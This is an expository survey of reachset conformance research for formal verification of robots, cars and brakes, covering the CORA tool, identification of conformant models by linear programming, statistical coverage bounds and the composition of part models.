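A robot's behaviour changes abruptly when it touches something. Tang and Althoff (2024), in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, model this with two modes, one for free motion and one for contact. A linear program computes the uncertainties in each mode and at the switch between them. An outer optimisation adjusts physical parameters such as the surface's stiffness and the height at which contact begins.

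Two three-joint robots, with reaches of 76 cm and 104 cm, hit a wooden board five times at each of seven speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s. Tang and Althoff fitted their first models to ten runs of the shorter robot, at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. These models enclosed every measurement at the three speeds in between, which had not been used in the fit. They did not capture the impacts at 0.25 m/s well, because the force tilted the robot's mounting. After Tang and Althoff added one run at 0.25 m/s to the fit, the new model enclosed the measurements at that speed and at 0.225 m/s.

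Tang and Althoff also added one run of the longer robot, at 0.2 m/s, to the original ten. The resulting model enclosed nearly all measurements of both robots at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. At 0.1 m/s, some positions of the longer robot were outside the reachable set, by less than 0.2 mm and for a twentieth of a second. They suggest adding test cases or enlarging the sets manually. Either would deal with this violation, but they found it only because they had measured the longer robot at that speed.

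Fitting two models to the same robot can also make a proof more precise. Tang and Althoff computed one model with tight bounds on the contact force, for checks such as whether the force could exceed 300 N, and another with tight bounds on position. If both models conform, the robot's outputs must lie in both reachable sets, so an engineer does not have to choose just one of the minimal models.

### What CORA can check and establish

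By 2023, CORA included conformance functions, and Althoff presented it as the first tool that can both check and establish reachset conformance. CORA refutes models on the same principle as the 2016 test, but it can also confirm a measurement. To be confirmed, the measurement and its whole margin of error must lie inside an underapproximation, a set certain to lie within the exact reachable set. If CORA can neither refute the model nor confirm the measurement, the result is inconclusive.

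Suppose the underapproximation for the 7-to-8 braking model runs from 24.5 to 25.5 m after two seconds. With a sensor error of up to half a metre, CORA can confirm a reading of 25 m. It leaves a reading of 25.3 m undecided because the possible range, 24.8 to 25.8 m, extends beyond the underapproximation, even though it lies inside the exact set of 24 to 26 m.

Showing that one model's reachable set encloses the other's proves conformance between the two models. For a real system, CORA can only check samples. Althoff notes that a finite number of measurements, even perfect ones, determines a model uniquely only in special cases, such as linear systems without disturbances or noise. Checks between models are useful when a supplier keeps a component's model secret. The customer can build a replica, verify the whole system with it, and check whether the supplier's component conforms to the replica.

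CORA establishes conformance by computing uncertainty sets for the initial state, the disturbances and the measurement errors. For linear models, it uses a linear program like the one for the robot arm. Althoff applies this approach to pedestrians filmed on a street in Zurich, treating their unknown acceleration as the disturbance and predicting their positions up to two seconds ahead.

For nonlinear models, the 2023 version adjusts box-shaped sets by a binary search in each dimension. Althoff demonstrates this on the same type of robot arm, using data from Liu and Althoff's earlier study, *Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots*. The data cover 152 sequences of motor torques, each applied 15 times from the same starting position. The model conformed only with torque disturbances of up to about 7 newton metres at two of the joints. Althoff calls the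 approach deliberately simple. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* later extended the methods for linear models to nonlinear ones.

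## Computing conformant models from data (2024 to 2026)

In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), Althoff and Laura Lützow, then a doctoral student in Munich, extended the linear program for the robot arm to nonlinear equations, such as those of a turning car.

### One linear program

The engineer supplies a nominal model, which predicts one behaviour for each test case. The engineer also decides where disturbances can enter the equations and in which directions, given by vectors g₁ to g_d. Only the scaling factors α₁ to α_d, which limit the disturbance in each direction, are unknown:

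W = { λ₁α₁g₁ + … + λ_dα_dg_d : −1 ≤ λᵢ ≤ 1 }.

For each test case, the algorithm runs the nominal model without disturbances, which gives a predicted output ȳₖ at each step k. It then linearises the equations around this run. The result is a set of matrices Dₖ,ᵢ, which describe how a small disturbance at step i changes the output at step k. A measured output yₖ is reachable if some permitted disturbances explain its deviation from the prediction:

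yₖ − ȳₖ = Dₖ,₀Gβ₀ + … + Dₖ,ₖGβₖ,  with |βᵢ| ≤ α.

G contains the vectors g₁ to g_d, and βᵢ gives the amount of each vector used at step i. These conditions are linear in α and β, so, as with the robot arm, a linear program can find the smallest sets that contain every measurement.

Suppose the nominal braking model decelerates at 7 m/s² and has two scaling factors, one for deceleration error and one for a constant position error. The wet car, which brakes at 6 m/s², is 0.5 m ahead of the prediction after one second and 2 m ahead after two. A position error of up to 2 m would explain both readings, but it would widen the set by 2 m in each direction both times. A deceleration error of up to 1 m/s² also explains both, and it widens the set by only 0.5 m in each direction after one second and 2 m after two. The program therefore selects the deceleration error, which gives the 6-to-8 m/s² model.

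This formulation avoids computing the faces of the zonotope. Lützow and Althoff timed both approaches on a chain of water tanks. With nine measured water levels, the program based on faces took over ten minutes, while this formulation took 0.31 seconds. With 100 levels, this formulation took 8.5 seconds.

Lützow and Althoff also fitted a model to EDGAR, an automated research vehicle, using 84 recordings of six time steps each. On 304 other recordings of ten steps, the reachable sets contained 98.9% of the measurements. When the algorithm also had to estimate three parameters of the car, such as its wheelbase, the figure fell to 93.6%, probably because the extra freedom let it fit the 84 recordings too closely. Tripling the uncertainty sets brought every measurement inside, and Lützow and Althoff attribute the large factor to outliers. They acknowledged having no mathematical guarantee for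 unseen data.

### Nonlinear models

The linear program uses linearised equations, which are accurate only near the nominal run. Gravity, for example, pulls a pendulum back in proportion to the sine of its angle, but a model linearised around the hanging position uses the angle itself. At 0.3 radians, the sine is 0.2955. The linearised model may therefore reach a measurement that the nonlinear model cannot.

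In 2024, Lützow and Althoff left the linearisation error to the verification algorithm, which had to add a bound on it. In November 2026, Lützow and colleagues built compensation for the error into the model. They gave the nonlinear model an extra disturbance at each step, whose permitted values include the negative of every possible error. A suitable disturbance can therefore cancel the error, so the nonlinear model can follow every run of the linearised one and reach every measurement that the linear program has enclosed.

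They tested this on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. With compensation, the models reproduced all the training data. Without it, simulation-conformant models covered only about 70% of test cases when the disturbances were largest. Compensation made the sets 7 to 30% larger. Standard reachability tools add their own bound on the linearisation error, so verification counts the error twice, which makes the sets larger than necessary.

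### What the data guarantee for an unseen test case

The same study supplies the missing guarantee. Coverage is the probability that the model is conformant for a new test case. Suppose the n recorded test cases and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. Then, averaged over all the data sets one might have recorded,

expected coverage ≥ 1 − d/(n + 1).

For example, if a braking model has one scaling factor, the program sets it to the largest deviation among the n recorded drives, so a new drive falls outside only if it deviates more than all of them. Each of the n + 1 drives is equally likely to have the largest deviation, so the new drive has it with probability 1/(n + 1). With d factors, at most d test cases determine the solution, so the probability is at most d/(n + 1). The amounts β don't count towards d, because each belongs to a single test case.

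The pendulum model has five scaling factors: starting angle, starting speed, torque, a disturbance of the angle, and sensor noise. With 500 test cases, expected coverage is at least 1 − 5/501, or about 0.99.

An average says little about one particular data set, which might be unluckily mild. A second bound therefore gives the confidence that coverage is at least 1 − ε:

confidence ≥ 1 − Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1.

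For the same pendulum data, the confidence that coverage is at least 95% exceeds 99.9999%. But the confidence that it is at least 99% is only about 56%, even though the guaranteed average coverage is 99%. Raising the coverage to 98% with 99.9999% confidence takes about 1,160 test cases.

Lützow and colleagues checked both bounds with 2,400 simulated data sets. Average coverage was always above the first bound. At 99% confidence, only five data sets fell below the second bound, which allowed for up to 24. The bounds were cautious because, for reachset and trace conformance, an average of fewer than three test cases, rather than five, determined the solution.

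Neither bound requires knowledge of the distribution, but both require future use to follow the same one, so a guarantee based on a thousand drives on dry roads does not extend to wet roads. When test cases overlap, as those from the robot arm did, n cannot simply be the number of test cases. High reliability also requires a lot of data, with about five million test cases needed to guarantee an expected failure rate of one in a million with five factors.

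### Neural networks and outliers

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns single predictions into sets, gives similar guarantees. It usually needs one part of the data to shape the sets and another to calibrate their size. In *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025), Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues instead place zonotopes inside a neural network and use one linear program to determine all their sizes from the same data. For classification, the method predicts a set of possible classes. In their experiments, the predicted sets were smaller than those of standard conformal methods and had similar coverage.

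In the quadrotor experiments, the method worked better without splitting the data. With 200 test cases, the program that used them all guaranteed 90% coverage with 86% confidence, while a version that set some aside for calibration guaranteed it with only 72% confidence. Actual coverage fell below 90% in up to 12 of 50 data sets with the split and in none without it.

Lützow, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction*, generalise the approach and allow outliers to be removed. Each round discards d test cases and adds d/(n + 1) to the bound on the expected failure rate. For the pendulum, discarding five of the 500 cases would lower the guaranteed average from 99% to 98%. They also point out that the bound on the average needs only exchangeable data, meaning every order of the test cases is equally likely. The confidence bound needs independent draws from one distribution.

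### Three relations compared

Because the linear program needs only different constraints for each relation, Lützow and colleagues could compare reachset, trace and simulation conformance directly. They used a simulated pendulum 5% longer than its model, a simulated quadrotor 5% heavier than its model, and measurements from a KUKA industrial robot. They fitted each model to 200 test cases, tested it on 100 others, and repeated this for 50 data sets. The quadrotor gave these results:

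| Model fitted for | Unseen output traces reproduced | Unseen states and outputs reproduced | Relative set size per output | Time to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 6.7 s |
| Trace conformance | 97% | 0% | 1.01 | 1.0 s |
| Simulation conformance | 100% | 98% | 1.67 | 0.5 s |

On the quadrotor, the trace-conformant sets were only 1% larger than the reachset-conformant ones, and on the pendulum the sizes were nearly equal. The slightly larger quadrotor model reproduces almost every unseen trace and therefore transfers temporal properties too. These size differences are small even though Roehm and colleagues argued in 2016 that trace conformance leads to bloated models, and *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* likewise named smaller uncertainties as an advantage of reachset conformance.

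The reachset-conformant models reproduced no traces because the program may explain each reading separately. For instance, an error in the pendulum's starting angle can cover a similar range of readings to sensor noise, but it can't make the readings jump up and down from one step to the next.

The separate explanations also make the reachset program slower. It needs a new set of unknowns β for each time step, so the number of unknowns grows with the square of the length of the test case, whereas the trace program uses one set throughout. For quadrotor test cases of 20 steps, the reachset program took 98 seconds on average and the trace program took 4.8 seconds.

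For smooth models like these, trace conformance looks like the better default. The comparison doesn't show whether this is also true for the hybrid automata of the 2016 paper, because the new method requires equations without sudden switches. The simulated test cases also lasted only half a second each.

Simulation conformance cost much more. Its sets were 67% larger per output, which for the quadrotor's two outputs means nearly three times the area.

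According to the summary in the text, reachset-conformant models reproduced none of the unseen traces, but in the table of results, the reachset-conformant robot models reproduced about 98% of them. This is probably because the robot model has a separate noise term for each joint, which can take a new value at every step. If this noise accounts for most of the uncertainty, almost any sequence of readings within the reachable sets is also a trace of the model.

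The error compensation also had a weakness on the robot. Friction in a joint changes direction abruptly when the joint reverses, and the model describes this with a very steep curve. Near zero speed, the bounds on the linearisation error grew without limit from step to step. Lützow and colleagues therefore could not report a set size for the simulation-conformant models when evaluating them over several steps, and gave the coverage of the linearised models instead. They also excluded one of the 50 data sets from the averages because the bounds diverged there for the reachset- and trace-conformant models. They had already omitted uncertainty in the motor torques from these models because it would have made the bounds diverge.

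All the robot test cases were random excerpts from the same 34 recorded movements, so the measured coverage is weak evidence of coverage for other movements.

### A brake on a test bench

In a second study from November 2026, Lützow and colleagues worked with Francesco Pio Urbano and Tobias Düser of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology to apply reachset conformance to a car brake. They recorded eight braking runs from 100 km/h under different conditions, including with a cold brake, a wet brake and a brake that had corroded for several days. Each recording lasted 1.5 seconds.

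A deterministic model fitted to all the conditions was much less accurate than models fitted to single runs. It would take 96 separate models to cover every combination of the listed temperatures and surfaces. Lützow and colleagues instead fitted one model with six scaling factors to six of the runs. Its reachable sets also enclosed the other two runs.

They write that the model covers unseen conditions with a statistical guarantee. With six factors and six test cases, the guaranteed expected coverage is at least 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. Reaching 99% would take 599 test cases. Even the 14% is doubtful, because the bound takes the nominal model as given and they fitted that model to the same six runs. They also chose the six runs to include every individual condition, so the remaining two were an easy test.

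Lützow and colleagues say that eight runs are enough to demonstrate the method, but that useful guarantees would need considerably more runs, covering more conditions and different input signals. All eight runs used the same commanded pressure, so the data contain no evidence about gentler braking.

A model computed from past data may not cover the system's behavior after the system changes. The team then doubled a gain in the pressure controller's software and recorded one new run. Pressure built up faster than before, and the old model did not fully cover it between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

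They repaired the model with a recursive method that Lützow and Althoff had published in 2025. It fits the new data without reusing the old data, but requires the new uncertainty set to contain the old one scaled by λ, a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the model still conforms to all the old data, and with λ = 0, the old data have no effect. The team chose 0.99, and the update raised the bound on the pressure disturbance from 1.30 to 1.71. The new sets enclose the new run by construction, but one run isn't enough to establish that they will enclose the next, and the formula gives no guarantee for six factors and one test case.

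In another experiment, the team treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a small neural network to predict its pressure. They added 18 scaling factors, and the linear program set all but two to zero. The resulting sets enclosed all eight runs but were wider than those of the physics-based model. The team had trained the network on all eight runs, so none were left to test it.

### Connecting models of parts

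The network describes only the hydraulic unit, so the team combined it with a separately fitted model of the friction between pad and disc. To justify this, they prove that if each part of a system has a reachset-conformant model, connecting the models in the same way as the parts gives a reachset-conformant model of the whole. The parts may be in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, provided that the feedback uses only earlier outputs.

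This could save a lot of work. If a machine has five parts and each comes in four variants, there are 1,024 possible machines but only 20 variants to model. Separate teams can model the variants before anyone assembles a prototype.

The coverage guarantees combine too. If the whole system leaves its reachable set, at least one part must have left its own, so the system's failure probability is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. With n test cases for each part, expected coverage is at least 1 − d/(n + 1), where d now counts the factors of all the parts. The combined brake model has 21 factors and eight test cases, so the bound is 1 − 21/9, which is negative and therefore guarantees nothing.

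The theorem also depends on what one model passes to the next. In the proof, the first model passes its reachable set at each step, and the next model must allow for every sequence of values within these sets, even sequences the first model could not produce.

Passing on only the first model's traces would not be enough. For example, the system from 2016 produces sine waves, and its reachset-conformant model produces constants. If a second part outputs the difference between successive values, its output is usually nonzero for the real system but always zero for the model's traces. Passing on the reachable sets instead lets the second part receive any value from −1 to 1 at each step, so it can output any difference from −2 to 2, which includes the real ones.

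The theorem does not in general cover merging the equations of two models and running a reachability tool on the result, because this passes traces from one model to the other. Lützow and colleagues write their combined brake model as merged equations, which is sound in their case because the braking torque depends only on the pressure at the same moment.

Passing whole sets from one model to the next makes the combined model less precise, because it includes signals that no part produces. Trace-conformant models connected in a chain avoid this problem. The first model can reproduce the real signal exactly, and the second can reproduce the real response to that signal, so their equations can be merged safely.
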